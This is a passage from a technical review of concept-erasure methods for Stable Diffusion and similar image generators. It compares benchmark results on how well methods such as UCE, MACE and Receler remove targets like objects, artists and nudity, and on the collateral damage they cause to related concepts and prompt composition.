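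A harmonic mean penalises a low value more than an ordinary average does, so two good scores can't fully make up for a bad one. Receler scores highest at 77.6, followed by AdvUnlearn and MACE at about 70, and UCE scores lowest at 49.3.

Receler ranks first even though recognition of retained concepts fell from 85.0% to 65.4%. UCE kept 82.7% but ranks last, because two of the score's three terms measure erasure and only one measures preservation. Receler would have scored 85.4 if it had done no harm to the related concepts, so the drop of almost a quarter in recognition lowered its score by about eight points.

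The ranking depends on this weighting. Artists have no generality score, so the same calculation has only one term for erasure and one for preservation. UCE then ranks first with 68.8 and Receler last with 36.5. For subsets and supersets, MACE leads with 75.3 and Receler is last again. A developer who wants to block explicit content above all else might reasonably accept Receler's losses in preservation, but someone removing one painter from a tool for illustrators probably would not. The separate scores are more useful to both than a combined rank.

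### Distortion that recognition scores miss

Because CLIP classification can miss distortions, Amara and colleagues also used Gecko, a question-answering score that works much like TIFA. They applied it to 6,246 image-prompt pairs from UCE, MACE and AdvUnlearn, with cat, goat, goldfish and Van Gogh as the targets.

The original model scored 77.6 on prompts for non-erased concepts. That score fell by 3.4 points with UCE, 9.8 with MACE and 9.0 with AdvUnlearn, and all three drops were statistically significant at the 1% level. Scores on prompts that named the target concept fell by between 26 and 46 points, but some of that drop is intended, because the answer to "Is there a cat?" should be no once the model has stopped drawing cats.

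Some of the questions tested only whether an object was present. On these, the original model scored 89.0% for prompts about visually similar objects, while UCE scored 80.3%, AdvUnlearn 83.1% and MACE 67.1%. So even UCE sometimes left out an object it should have kept. The team inspected a sample of questions and images by hand and found that the lower scores did reflect missing or poorly drawn objects. The detector is still imperfect, and four targets are too few to rank the methods with much confidence.

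The team measured visible flaws with a model that other researchers had trained on people's detailed feedback about generated images. The model gives each image an aesthetic score and an artefact score, which is higher when there are fewer distortions. When the team erased "cat", the artefact score for related animals fell from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, 73.5 with MACE and 74.6 with AdvUnlearn. UCE usually kept related concepts recognisable, but here it distorted them at least as much as the other two methods.

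Common flaws included misplaced body parts, cropped or shrunken subjects and a general loss of sharpness. After the erasure of "lock", artefact scores for its partner also fell, from 85.2 to between 66.2 and 78.9, but aesthetic scores stayed the same or rose slightly, so images can evidently contain more errors without becoming less attractive. The team did not use this model on artistic styles, because its developers had not trained it to judge them. There is therefore no comparable measure of distortion for styles, which had some of the heaviest losses.

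The researchers also asked eleven people from their own institution to compare images. Each participant saw 50 pairs of images of retained concepts, with one image from the original model and one from a model altered with UCE, in random order. For each pair, participants chose which image was better overall, which had fewer distortions and which matched the text label better, or gave a neutral answer. They tended to prefer the original on quality and distortion. Their preference was closer to neutral on the match with the label, which fits UCE's good recognition scores. Nine other people compared AdvUnlearn with the original and gave similar answers.

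This supports the automated scores, but the study is small. Its 1,650 answers for UCE came from only eleven people, so they are far from 1,650 independent judgements. The participants work at the same institution and may notice flaws that ordinary users would overlook. They also saw no images of unrelated concepts, so the study can't show whether the harm was greater for related concepts.

### Retain sets, anchors and joint erasure

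If erasing "cat" harms related concepts such as tigers, those concepts can be added to the retain set. Amara and colleagues tried this one concept at a time, adding the tiger and then the panther, for example. The altered model then drew the retained animals more reliably, so over-erasure decreased. But distortions remained, and the erased concept became more likely to return, partly or in full, as they added more related concepts. They describe this trade-off mainly through example images, so it is unclear how often the erased concept returned or how much protection each added concept gave.

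Anchor concepts did not solve the problem either. The team redirected Van Gogh to "Post-Impressionism" and Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity, to "Internet meme", but the models still had trouble producing good images of retained concepts. Two examples can't rule out that better anchors would help, and later work suggests they do. *UnHype* (2026), which presents another erasure method, compares suitable anchors with an empty prompt. Images of related subjects such as golf clubs matched their prompts better when the method redirected "golf ball" to "a sports ball" than when it redirected it to the empty prompt. The same held for every class in the comparison, though the usual COCO score did not show the difference.

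These results are compatible with EraseBench's, because an image can match its prompt and still be distorted. They also don't identify a single anchor that suits every purpose. *SELECT* (2025) reports that concepts differ considerably in how sensitive they are to the choice of anchor, and that side effects are concentrated among the target's near neighbours.

More surprisingly, erasing a target along with its paraphrases gave similar concepts an average artefact score of 78.3, compared with 71.9 for erasing the target alone and 71.4 for erasing it with unrelated targets. So removing "kitten" and "tabby" as well as "cat" may leave cleaner images of similar animals. This would be useful if it holds for other methods and models, but the artefact score only measures flaws, so a clean picture of the wrong animal could still score well.

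### The retain-set trade-off in two dimensions

The UCE formula shows how protecting a relative can bring the target back. Suppose that text embeddings have only two dimensions and that $W^{\text{old}}$ is the identity matrix, so each concept's output starts out equal to its embedding. The target is $(1,0)$, and the edit should send it to zero. The preserved set contains only $(0,1)$. One matrix meets both demands exactly:

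$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the developer has not listed a related concept at $(0.8, 0.6)$, the edit moves it to $(0, 0.6)$, and it loses everything it had in common with the target.

The developer then adds this concept to the preserved set. Its embedding is 0.8 times the target plus 0.6 times $(0,1)$, so no matrix can send the target to zero and keep both of the others unchanged. UCE instead finds the compromise with the smallest total squared error. With all three embeddings included, the formula gives

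$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1.64 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 1.36\end{pmatrix}, \quad M^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.68 & -0.24\\ -0.24 & 0.82\end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix}0.32 & 0.24\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The related concept recovers to $(0.4, 0.6)$, but the target returns as $(0.32, 0)$. Even $(0,1)$, which the first edit did not change, shifts to $(0.24, 1)$. If the developer protects two related concepts that both have the embedding $(0.8, 0.6)$, they recover further, to about $(0.53, 0.6)$, but the target also increases to $(0.43, 0)$. This matches EraseBench, where each added related concept made the target more likely to return.

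The example illustrates a mechanism but does not prove that it caused the EraseBench result. Stable Diffusion 1.4's text embeddings have 768 dimensions, so a few names may not conflict as directly as they do in the example. UCE still compromises in practice because its extra preservation term, described in *Empty SPACE*, covers every direction in that space. But a remnant of the target in one layer may not be visible in the finished image, and Amara and colleagues did not trace the returning cats to these matrices.

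*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) presents CARE, a later method that deliberately makes a similar compromise. CARE estimates how much of the target's direction overlaps with retained concepts and removes less of the shared part. In some tests, this slightly weakened the erasure of one target but kept images of the retained concepts closer to the originals.

### Whether better methods could avoid the trade-off

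Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that no method can fully avoid this trade-off when concepts overlap inside the model. They recorded activations, the internal values that a prompt produces in a cross-attention layer. Each concept occupies a region of the possible activations. The target's entanglement coefficient, $\kappa$, is the fraction of its region that other concepts also occupy. They estimated $\kappa$ by counting how many of the target's sampled activations lay close to an activation from a neighbouring concept. The estimate was 0.89 for "dog", whose neighbours include "puppy" and "labrador", and 0.27 for "castle".

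Their main theorem is

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the target, and $\gamma$ limits the average change in activations for other concepts. $L$ limits how quickly the probability of drawing a concept can change as its activations change. If the target never appears and $\kappa$ is above zero, $\gamma$ must also be above zero, so some change to other concepts is unavoidable. The theorem depends on assumptions that the team could only test on samples. It also applies to activations, and a changed activation doesn't always mean a worse image.

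The experiments are more direct evidence of visible harm. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on object concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, including some designed to protect retained concepts. They also used indirect prompts, such as one that mentions a jockey at a racetrack but no horse. With STEREO, which resists attacks well, the target appeared for only 3.5% of indirect prompts, but the method scored 18.0 for preserving neighbouring concepts. SEOT, which changes the prompt's embedding during generation, scored 85.1 for preserving neighbouring concepts, but the target appeared for 24.5% of indirect prompts. None of the thirteen methods did well at both suppressing the target and preserving its neighbours.

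STEREO's damage also increased with the estimated overlap. Its preservation score was 32.0 when the target was "castle", which has little overlap, and 1.8 when it was "dog". This is better evidence for entanglement than a few heatmaps, because the team measured overlap separately from damage. But 32.0 is still a poor score, so STEREO's erasure method probably accounts for much of the harm. I-CARE's attempt to predict damage from similarity was also less successful, which is another reason to think overlap isn't a complete explanation.

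EraseBench relies on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the problem also occurs in at least two newer generators. Wang and colleagues found the same link between overlap and damage on SDXL, a larger successor, and selective damage to neighbouring concepts on FLUX. The exact losses in EraseBench may not carry over to either model.

The FLUX result also limits what the two-dimensional example can explain. In that example, the text embeddings of the target and its relative overlap. In the embeddings from FLUX's T5 text encoder, the team found no measurable overlap for any of their five targets, yet erasing the targets still damaged neighbouring concepts. The concepts may overlap later, in the network that removes the noise, even if the text encoder keeps them apart.

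## Compound prompts: surviving sub-concepts, misplaced attributes and lost composition

EraseBench's main scores measure whether an image still shows one subject, but users often ask for combinations of objects and attributes, such as a blue couch beside a potted plant. If "couch" has been erased, the couch may still appear because the prompt calls it blue, or it may disappear and the plant may appear blue instead. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) measures both failures with a benchmark called Side Effect Evaluation (SEE). *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) examines the broader question of whether a model can still combine ordinary objects correctly after nudity has been erased.

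### How SEE builds its prompts

Every SEE prompt follows the pattern "An image of a [size] [color] [material] [object]". The sizes are small, medium and large, the colours are red, green and blue, and the materials are wooden, rubber and metallic. A prompt can omit any of the three attributes, so each object has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car". With 79 everyday objects from COCO, this makes 5,056 prompts. The pattern is easy to score, but it produces requests that few users would make, such as a medium green rubber giraffe.

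The prompts form a hierarchy. The top level has 11 categories, such as vehicle, food and furniture. Each category contains objects, and each object has variants with attributes below it. Erasing a concept should remove everything below it and leave everything else alone. For example, after "car" is erased, the model should no longer draw a red car but should still draw a bus.

Saha and colleagues tested UCE, MACE, ESD, AdvUnlearn, RECE and SPM on Stable Diffusion 1.4. RECE repeats closed-form edits like UCE's, each time looking for an embedding that still brings the target back. SPM adds small trained adapters to the model. They generated four images per prompt, using the same seeds before and after erasure, and checked the images with CLIP and three vision-language models. The four detectors' averages differed by less than three points.

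The table shows the CLIP results in per cent. The first two columns come from prompts for a single object. The last two come from prompts that pair the target with a second object and give an attribute only to the target.

| Model | Target and its variants | Retained concepts | Attribute on the target | Attribute on the other object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
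| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 24.4 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 29.3 | 58.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 32.9 | 60.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 27.5 | 60.0 |

### Variants of the target and its neighbours

Even the most effective method, RECE, left the target or one of its variants recognisable in 23% of images. Survival was more common when the prompt differed more from the target's bare name. Models altered to erase "bird" no longer drew a bird for "an image of a bird", but they still drew one for "an image of a red bird". A likely reason is that the text encoder adjusts each word's embedding to the words around it, so "bird" has a somewhat different embedding in each prompt. An edit fitted to one embedding may miss the other.

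Some objects were much harder to erase than others, though the raw scores exaggerate the difference between forks and cars. After RECE erased "fork", CLIP still recognised a fork in 12.9% of images, compared with 37.3% for the original model, so about a third of the recognisable forks survived. After RECE erased "car", CLIP still recognised a car in 68.1% of images, compared with 95.3% for the original model, so about 70% of the recognisable cars survived.

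Retained concepts degraded most when they were close to the target. Erasing "cup" reduced recognition of wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47% across the four methods tested on this pair. Erasing "blue couch" stopped the models from drawing a blue chair. In one example with a much less obvious connection, the models had trouble drawing a red clock after "large bed" was erased.

The average loss on retained concepts is surprisingly large. UCE lost 25 points in SEE, where most retained objects have little to do with the target, but only 2.3 points on close relatives in EraseBench. In the UCE paper's own object test, accuracy on the other classes rose slightly. The scoring may explain part of the gap. Saha and colleagues count a red bus that comes out white as damage to a neighbouring concept, so a lost colour can lower the score even when the object is fine.

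But this explanation is less convincing given that the original model scored 92% on prompts full of unlikely attributes, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 often ignores or assigns to the wrong thing. The detectors may have been lenient about attributes, in which case missing attributes can't explain much of the later loss. Scoring the object and each attribute separately would settle this.

### What the 80% figure for evasion counts

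The second test, which the team calls evasion, erases a whole category, such as "vehicle", and then prompts the model for members of it, for example a car, a bus or a red car. CLIP assigns each resulting image to one of the category names, and the reported percentage is the share it still assigns to the erased category. With UCE, the figure for vehicles was 94.2%, compared with 95.7% for the original model, so the erasure had almost no effect on prompts for particular vehicles.

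In the paper's introduction, evasion exceeds 80% in six categories, but in the results section it does so in eight of eleven. In the detailed CLIP results, evasion exceeds 80% for all six methods in seven categories: vehicle, outdoor, animal, sports, food, furniture and appliance. It ranges from 75% to 82% for accessories and electronic goods, and from 57% to 66% for kitchen items and indoor objects.

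These percentages should be compared with the original model's scores, because CLIP doesn't always assign an object to its official category even before erasure. For indoor objects, the original score was only 86.0%, so ESD's 62.2% is a fall of about 24 points. Kitchen items fell by between 28 and 36 points. Erasing a category's name therefore affects some of its members, but in most categories the change was small, and in a few cases the score rose. After UCE erased "animal", CLIP recognised animals in 94.8% of images, up from 92.6%.

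The UCE formula makes this result less surprising, because an edit to "vehicle" affects "car" only to the extent that their embeddings overlap. The model learned to draw cars from captions that mostly used the word "car", so it can still draw them if the overlap is small. This explanation applies only to UCE, and the other methods had similar scores even though they work differently.

### How the couch's colour reaches the plant

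Saha and colleagues tested for attribute leakage by prompting for two objects and giving an attribute only to the one targeted for erasure, as in "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant". Precise erasure of "couch" would leave a potted plant of an ordinary colour. In their example, the original model drew the couch and the plant, while the model after erasure drew no couch and two blue potted plants.

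The word "blue" is still in the prompt, and its embedding still steers the model toward generating something blue. Without a couch in the picture, the plant is the most obvious object to take the colour. A test that checked only whether the couch was gone, or only whether there was a potted plant, would count this image as a success.

The reported leakage of 17.13% to 26.08% is the increase in percentage points over the original model, not the share of images in which an attribute moves. CLIP detected the attribute on the second object, where it did not belong, in 35.0% of the original model's images. After erasure, this share rose to between 52.1% (UCE) and 61.1% (SPM), depending on the method.

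Erasure increased the leakage of colour more than that of size, although the paper concludes that size leaks most because its rate was highest after erasure. The second object had the target's colour in 20.4% of images before erasure and in 45.5% to 50.1% afterwards. For size, the rate rose from 55.3% to between 66.5% and 76.0%. It was already high before erasure, perhaps because it is hard to judge whether a doughnut is "large" when nothing else in the picture gives the scale. Colour had the largest increase with UCE, RECE and MACE, while material had a slightly larger one with SPM. Leakage of colour is also easier to verify by eye.

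All six altered models leaked more than the original, which supports Saha and colleagues' conclusion that effective erasure brings leakage. Across the methods, however, stronger erasure did not go with more leakage. RECE erased the target most thoroughly and had the second-lowest leakage, while SPM was worst on both. The two methods held the same positions for retained concepts, so a method can evidently be weak at erasure and still harm the rest of the image.

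### Evidence from attention maps

Attention maps, such as those in the EraseBench paper, offer some support for this account of leakage. For the prompt "a wooden bench and a bird", the original model's attention to "wooden" falls on the bench. After "bench" is erased, it moves to the bird, and the model draws a wooden bird. The same happens to "large" when the prompt pairs a large couch with a doughnut, even though the attempted erasure fails to remove the couch.

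These maps show where the attribute goes, but they don't prove that the shift in attention causes the leakage. The attention at each location depends on the half-finished image, so the bird's region could attend to "wooden" because the bird already looks wooden. Researchers could test this by fixing the attention map during generation and checking whether the bird still turns to wood.

Saha and colleagues also measured how widely attention to the target's own name spreads over the image. In an ordinary model, attention to an object's name is concentrated when the object appears and scattered when it is missing. After erasure, they found the reverse, which they call counterintuitive. When a couch survived, attention to "couch" spread over the background, and when it was gone, attention was concentrated in one region. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that in a failed erasure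 the couch appears through other words or parts of the network.

### Erasing variants one at a time or all at once

Since variants of a target survive its erasure, a developer could try to erase the variants too. Saha and colleagues erased all 63 variants of an object, either at once or one after another, and found the gradual approach significantly more effective. In the published examples for "teddy bear", all four methods still produced something like a teddy bear after the variants were erased at once, but none did after gradual erasure. For "couch", RECE and MACE still produced couch-like objects after gradual erasure.

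A simple version of UCE shows why the order of operations can matter. Suppose that the 63 variants share one component, which starts with a strength of 1 and should fall to 0. The terms that preserve other concepts pull it toward its previous value with a weight of 10. Erasing all 63 variants at once means choosing the strength $w$ that minimises

$$63w^2 + 10(w-1)^2$$

The solution is $w = 10/73$, or about 0.14. Erasing them one at a time minimises $w^2 + 10(w - w_{\text{prev}})^2$ at each step, where $w_{\text{prev}}$ is the strength left by the step before. Each step multiplies the strength by $10/11$, so after 63 steps it is $(10/11)^{63}$, or about 0.002.

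Gradual erasure is stronger in this example because each step preserves the model left by the previous step rather than the original. Retained concepts that share the component would drift in the same way. The comparison in SEE measures only how often the target survives, so it is unclear whether the stronger erasure also did more harm. The example applies to closed-form edits and may not explain the results for SPM, which relies on training.

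The experiment also assumes that a model without any of the 63 variants should be unable to draw the object at all. But the only colours on the list are red, green and blue, and a developer who has erased couches in those colours might still want the model to draw a brown one. Strictly, the sizes small, medium and large cover every couch, but few developers would name all three if they meant to remove couches altogether.

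### Which methods the SEE results cover

The paper's limitations section states that the study focuses on closed-form methods and excludes fine-tuning methods, which might have different side effects. But the main results include ESD, AdvUnlearn and SPM, which depend on training, and MACE, which partly does. The stated scope is more accurate for the analyses of attention and gradual erasure, which cover only UCE, RECE, MACE and SPM.

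In the main tests, ESD and AdvUnlearn had much the same side effects as the four other methods, which suggests that the problem is not limited to closed-form edits. Those four also gave similar results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, with the main averages differing by only about a point, even though version 2.1 uses a different text encoder. All three models are old, and SEE has no results for newer generators such as FLUX.

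### Composition after the erasure of nudity

SEE's leakage prompts always name the target, whereas *Erasure or Erosion?* tests whether erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 harms the model's performance on prompts unrelated to nudity. It uses two established benchmarks, T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval. T2I-CompBench++ includes prompts for attribute binding (giving each object its own colour, shape or texture), spatial relations and counting. GenEval uses an object detector to check similar abilities, such as drawing the right number of objects or placing one to the left of another.

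According to *Erasure or Erosion?*, methods that erase nudity strongly often substantially harm attribute binding, spatial relations and counting, while methods that preserve these abilities often fail to erase nudity reliably. In the example images, ACE and SPM keep the structure of the scene, but the more aggressive EraseDiff and SalUn lose objects or repeatedly produce much the same scene. Different prompts used different seeds, so identical starting noise can't explain the repetition.

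The study describes the trade-off as consistent, but two of its results are exceptions. ACE had an erasure rate of 99.5% with no average loss of composition, and one version of ResAlign reached 100% with an average loss of 2.8%. Strong erasure therefore doesn't require heavy damage in this setting. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' theorem, under which some harm is unavoidable only where the target overlaps with retained concepts. Nobody has measured that overlap for these prompts, but nudity probably has little in common with a red book beside a blue vase. If so, the losses with EraseDiff and SalUn are more likely to come from the methods than from a general limit on erasure.

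GenEval gives weaker evidence than its several categories suggest. The study reports it for only 12 of 17 models, and its position score reveals little about the damage from erasure. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 placed objects correctly in only 3.3% of images (a score of 0.033), so erasure can lower the score by at most 3.3 percentage points. The claim about spatial relations therefore depends more on the spatial prompts in T2I-CompBench++.

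A composition score can also fall because the model draws single objects less reliably, even if it is no worse at combining them. Suppose a model draws each requested object in 90% of images and the two objects in a prompt fail independently. Both then appear in 81% of images. If erasure lowers the rate for single objects to 80%, the rate for pairs falls by 17 points, to 64%. For SalUn and EraseDiff, which sometimes repeat one scene whatever the prompt, a low counting score may reflect a more basic failure to follow prompts. Comparing each model's scores for single objects and for pairs would help to separate these failures from a loss of composition.

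### Why the two studies are hard to compare

One study erased everyday objects and the other erased nudity, but both found that attributes end up on the wrong object more often after erasure. This agreement suggests that the problem isn't limited to prompts that name the target. The sizes of the effects can't be compared, because each study used its own prompts and scores, and SEE's original model does far better on attributes than expected from results on other tests.

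In SEE, SPM leaked attributes more than any other method, but in *Erasure or Erosion?* it was among those that preserved the structure of the scene. Both results can be correct, because SPM's adapters are meant to act strongly only when a prompt resembles the target. SEE's prompts name the target, so they would activate the adapters fully, while a prompt about books and vases would hardly activate an adapter trained to remove nudity. A developer who read only one of the studies could misjudge SPM.

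Neither design covers the other's main case. SEE does not include prompts with two retained objects and no target, and the composition benchmarks do not mention nudity. HUB's selective alignment score measures whether the other things named in a prompt still appear when the prompt also names an erased target.

### Failed erasure or disagreement about the target

Whether a surviving sub-concept counts as a failure depends on what the developer meant to erase. If a model still generates a red bird after "bird" is erased, that is plainly residual generation, because the prompt names the target and asks for an ordinary example of it. It is less clear whether a pizza generated after "food" is erased counts as a failure, because pizza is food but the erasure method received only the word "food", with no list of what it should cover.

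For some of SEE's categories, the expected result is doubtful. They follow COCO's groupings, in which "outdoor" contains fire hydrants, stop signs, parking meters and benches, and "furniture" contains potted plants and toilets. A developer who erased "outdoor" would more likely mean landscapes than parking meters, so a model that still draws a parking meter afterwards is weak evidence about the quality of the erasure. The couch example has a similar problem, because the paper describes the potted plant as unrelated to the couch even though both belong to its furniture category.

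The disagreement doesn't excuse the results for vehicles, animals or food, whose members are obvious. It also matters little to someone who has to remove a kind of content completely. If the target is nudity or a studio's characters, the removal has failed when a user can still get the content by naming an example of it, whatever definition the method used. The SEE results mean that entering a category's name does not reliably erase the category.

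Later papers have tried to define the target's scope more clearly. *DyME* (2025) introduces a benchmark with explicit levels, from a single character to a series and then a brand, and reports that more individual concepts survive erasure as the target widens. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) instead starts from a list of specific targets, groups them by their similarity in CLIP and uses a language model to name what each group has in common, such as "bird" for jay, macaw and bald eagle. It then suppresses each group's members together. The developer specifies those members, but an erasure guided by the word "bird" might also affect unlisted birds such as sparrows.

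*A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) argues that a single keyword defines a concept too narrowly, and it represents the target as a distribution instead. In tests on celebrities, this improved one measure of erasure by roughly 50% over keyword-based versions of the same methods. Unrelated concepts also survived better across the paper's experiments, so a broader description of the target doesn't always do more damage elsewhere. But a broader description is most likely to erase close relatives of the target by mistake, such as "bus" when the target is "car", and the retention result doesn't cover those.

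## Seven methods on six criteria: the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

EraseBench and SEE each focus on one or two kinds of damage. The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (HUB) tests more kinds on the same altered models, so it can show whether a method that does well on one criterion does badly on another. Moon and colleagues erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods: ESD, UCE, Receler, MACE, Concept Ablation, Selective Amnesia and Safe Latent Diffusion.

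The 33 targets are things someone might really ask a developer to remove. Ten are celebrities, ten are artists' styles and ten are characters such as Pikachu and Mickey Mouse. The other three are kinds of unsafe content: nudity, violence and disturbing images. For each method, the benchmark uses a separate altered model for each celebrity, artist and character, but a single model to suppress all three kinds of unsafe content.

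### Prompts and detectors

A language model wrote about 10,000 English prompts per target. It first listed attributes that could vary, such as setting, clothing or facial expression, and then wrote scenes from random combinations of up to three of them. One prompt describes Pikachu in a knight's armour, holding a sword. The 5,000 translated prompts and 1,000 adversarial ones bring the total to 16,000 per target.

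The published example prompts for celebrities and characters all name the target, so they vary the scene much more than the wording. HUB's prompts for unsafe content need no keyword, and one of them describes people fleeing a bombed city. The Q16 detector flagged as unsafe 64.7% of the images the original model generated from these prompts, compared with 33.9% for the commonly used I2P prompts.

To detect celebrities, Moon and colleagues used a face-recognition model with a reported accuracy of 98%. For characters and styles, they used a vision-language model, InternVL2.5-8B. It receives the test image and three images that the original model generated from the same prompt. It checks that at least one of the three shows the target, describes the features that identify it, and then looks for those features in the test image.

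On images whose content was known, this detector found the character in 83.2% of the images that showed it and wrongly reported it in 1.5% of those that didn't. For styles, the figures were 82.5% and 4.7%. Because the detector misses targets far more often than it reports absent ones, the published scores probably understate how often an erased character still appears.

The accuracy for styles is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test images came from five broad movements, such as Impressionism and ukiyo-e, whereas HUB's targets are individual painters. In one published example, the prompt places Édouard Manet himself at a café table, and the detector's reasons for reporting a match include the sitter's beard and hat.

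### How each criterion is computed

Faithfulness covers erasure and image quality. To measure erasure, the benchmark generates images from the 10,000 English prompts and calculates the target proportion, which is the share of those images in which the detector finds the target. It measures image quality with FID on 30,000 COCO captions and an automated aesthetic score for images generated from the target's own prompts.

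Alignment measures how well images follow their prompts. On COCO captions, the main score comes from ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences. Selective alignment uses 1,000 prompts that contain the target and measures whether the altered model still draws everything else. A language model lists the physical things in each prompt apart from the target and writes a question about each one. A vision-language model then answers the questions from the image. For a prompt about Sonic in sunglasses, sitting on a rock by a lake with a fish in it, the questions are about the sunglasses, the rock, the lake and the fish. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

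This is close to the check missing from the standard criteria of efficacy, generality and specificity. But it only covers whether things are present, so the blue potted plant in SEE's couch example would pass. The benchmark doesn't apply it to unsafe content, which tends to affect the meaning of the whole prompt.

Pinpoint-ness measures over-erasure among the 100 terms from WordNet, a lexical database, that CLIP scores as closest to the target. Moon and colleagues generated ten images per term with the prompt "a photo of" followed by the term, and counted how many depicted it. This procedure finds related terms that few people would list by hand, such as banana and lemon for Pikachu, or Darwin and Woolf for Van Gogh. But the closest terms to "nudity" could also include synonyms, which a good erasure should block.

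The benchmark tests multilingual robustness with 1,000 prompts per target, which a language model translated into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. It tests attack robustness with prompts optimised to bring the target back. Both scores are the share of images that show the target, so lower is better. Efficiency covers computing time, memory and storage, but the time score leaves out any extra work during generation.

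### The main results

The original model drew a recognisable celebrity in 62.8% of images, and the average across the four categories was 64.9%. The baseline for an altered model's score is therefore about 65%, not 100%. The table gives averages over the categories, in per cent except for FID, ImageReward and time. Higher is better for ImageReward, selective alignment and pinpoint-ness, and lower is better for the rest.

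| Model | Target proportion | FID | ImageReward | Selective alignment | Pinpoint-ness | Other languages | Under attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9 | 13.2 | 0.17 | 56.4 | 59.2 | 48.9 | 49.1 | 0 |
| Receler | 8.6 | 15.2 | 0.01 | 49.7 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 100 |
| ESD | 14.3 | 14.5 | −0.08 | 54.8 | 26.0 | 6.9 | 14.8 | 106 |
| MACE | 14.8 | 15.3 | −0.35 | 56.6 | 30.6 | 12.2 | 12.5 | 140 |
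| Selective Amnesia | 17.3 | 32.6 | −0.32 | 50.8 | 13.1 | 8.0 | 16.6 | 29,980 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 22.8 | 16.6 | 0.08 | 56.9 | 50.2 | 8.6 | 19.6 | 0 |
| UCE | 25.0 | 13.8 | 0.19 | 57.7 | 53.5 | 11.6 | 25.2 | 0.1 |
| Concept Ablation | 30.1 | 14.2 | 0.13 | 60.1 | 52.8 | 19.8 | 28.0 | 37 |

Receler ranks first on all three measures of erasure but last on selective alignment, where Concept Ablation, the weakest at erasure, ranks first. On pinpoint-ness, the four methods that left the target in fewer than 20% of images drew at most 32% of related concepts correctly, while the other three drew at least half. Strong erasure doesn't fully explain this damage, since Selective Amnesia erased less than Receler but did much more harm. Selective Amnesia also took almost three weeks of computing per target.

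The COCO scores hardly reflect the losses among related concepts. When MACE erased characters, FID improved slightly, from 13.2 to 13.0, but pinpoint-ness fell from 57.8% to 38.3%. UCE scored higher on ImageReward than the original model, but its pinpoint-ness also fell.

Several altered models beat the original on selective alignment. Moon and colleagues suggest that a scene is easier to draw with one fewer thing in it. The figures for Pikachu fit this explanation. The original model drew 37.1% of the other things in Pikachu prompts, while MACE drew 73.4% after erasing Pikachu. But erasing Buzz Lightyear with ESD reduced the share from 54.2% to 29.8%.

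### Differences between kinds of target

UCE left the target in 25.0% of images on average, but the rate varied widely, from 0.1% for celebrities and 3.4% for characters to 36.3% for styles and 60.3% for unsafe content. It had almost no effect on unsafe content, which Moon and colleagues suspect is hard to erase because so many words can evoke it. UCE redirects particular embeddings, and a prompt about a bombed city may not contain any of them.

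UCE nearly avoids the trade-off on characters. It erased them slightly more thoroughly than ESD, and its pinpoint-ness was 50.3%, compared with 32.9% for ESD and 57.8% for the original model. But it could still severely damage closely related concepts. After UCE erased Mickey Mouse, Minnie Mouse went from appearing in nine images in ten to appearing in none.

MACE's result for unsafe content may reflect damage to the model more than successful erasure. Q16 flagged 34.4% of the MACE model's images for English prompts, 35.4% for translations and 36.0% for adversarial prompts. For the original model, the figures were 64.7%, 32.2% and 79.6%. The MACE model's ImageReward on ordinary captions was very low, at −1.40. Much of each prompt probably had no effect on its images, which would explain why the three rates were so similar.

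### Translated and adversarial prompts

Stable Diffusion 1.5 follows prompts in other languages less well than in English, so even before unlearning it generated the targets less often from translated prompts. A low score in Spanish or German is therefore evidence of effective unlearning only if it is well below the original model's score in that language.

Concept Ablation's score for celebrities worsened from 2.2% to 12.8% when the prompts were translated. Most of the increase came from two people. Taylor Swift appeared in 2.1% of images for English prompts and 44.4% for translated ones, and Tom Cruise in 0.5% and 37.5%. Their names are spelt the same in all five languages, so the surrounding words must have caused the increase, much as "red" brought back the bird in SEE. The paper doesn't explain why the other eight celebrities stayed below 10%.

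The attack scores need the same comparison with the original model. The adversarial prompts for Taylor Swift produced her in only 6.1% of the original model's images, so a near-zero score for her after erasure means little.

The published tables also contain apparent errors. For French, German and Italian, the results for Safe Latent Diffusion and MACE on characters are identical to those on artists. Averaging only Spanish and Portuguese gives Safe Latent Diffusion about 23% on characters, instead of the reported 15%. The average pinpoint-ness values for celebrities and styles are swapped between the summary and the detailed results. Receler's FID is about 26 for SpongeBob and Stitch, nearly the same as Selective Amnesia's, but below 15 for the other eight characters. These errors have little effect on the overall averages.

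### Why UCE comes first in the ranking

Moon and colleagues ranked the methods on nine scores and averaged the ranks. UCE came first with an average of 2.8, followed by Receler with 3.3, while Selective Amnesia was last with 5.7. Yet UCE was sixth of seven on both the target proportion and attack robustness. It still came first overall because five of the nine scores measure image quality or preservation and only three measure erasure.

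If erasure and preservation each counted for half and efficiency were left out, Receler would lead with 2.8 and UCE would have 3.4. UCE came last in EraseBench's combined score for objects, which gave erasure twice the weight of preservation. The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark's conclusion that no method does well on everything doesn't depend on these weights.

### Which findings recur in SafeRedir's comparison

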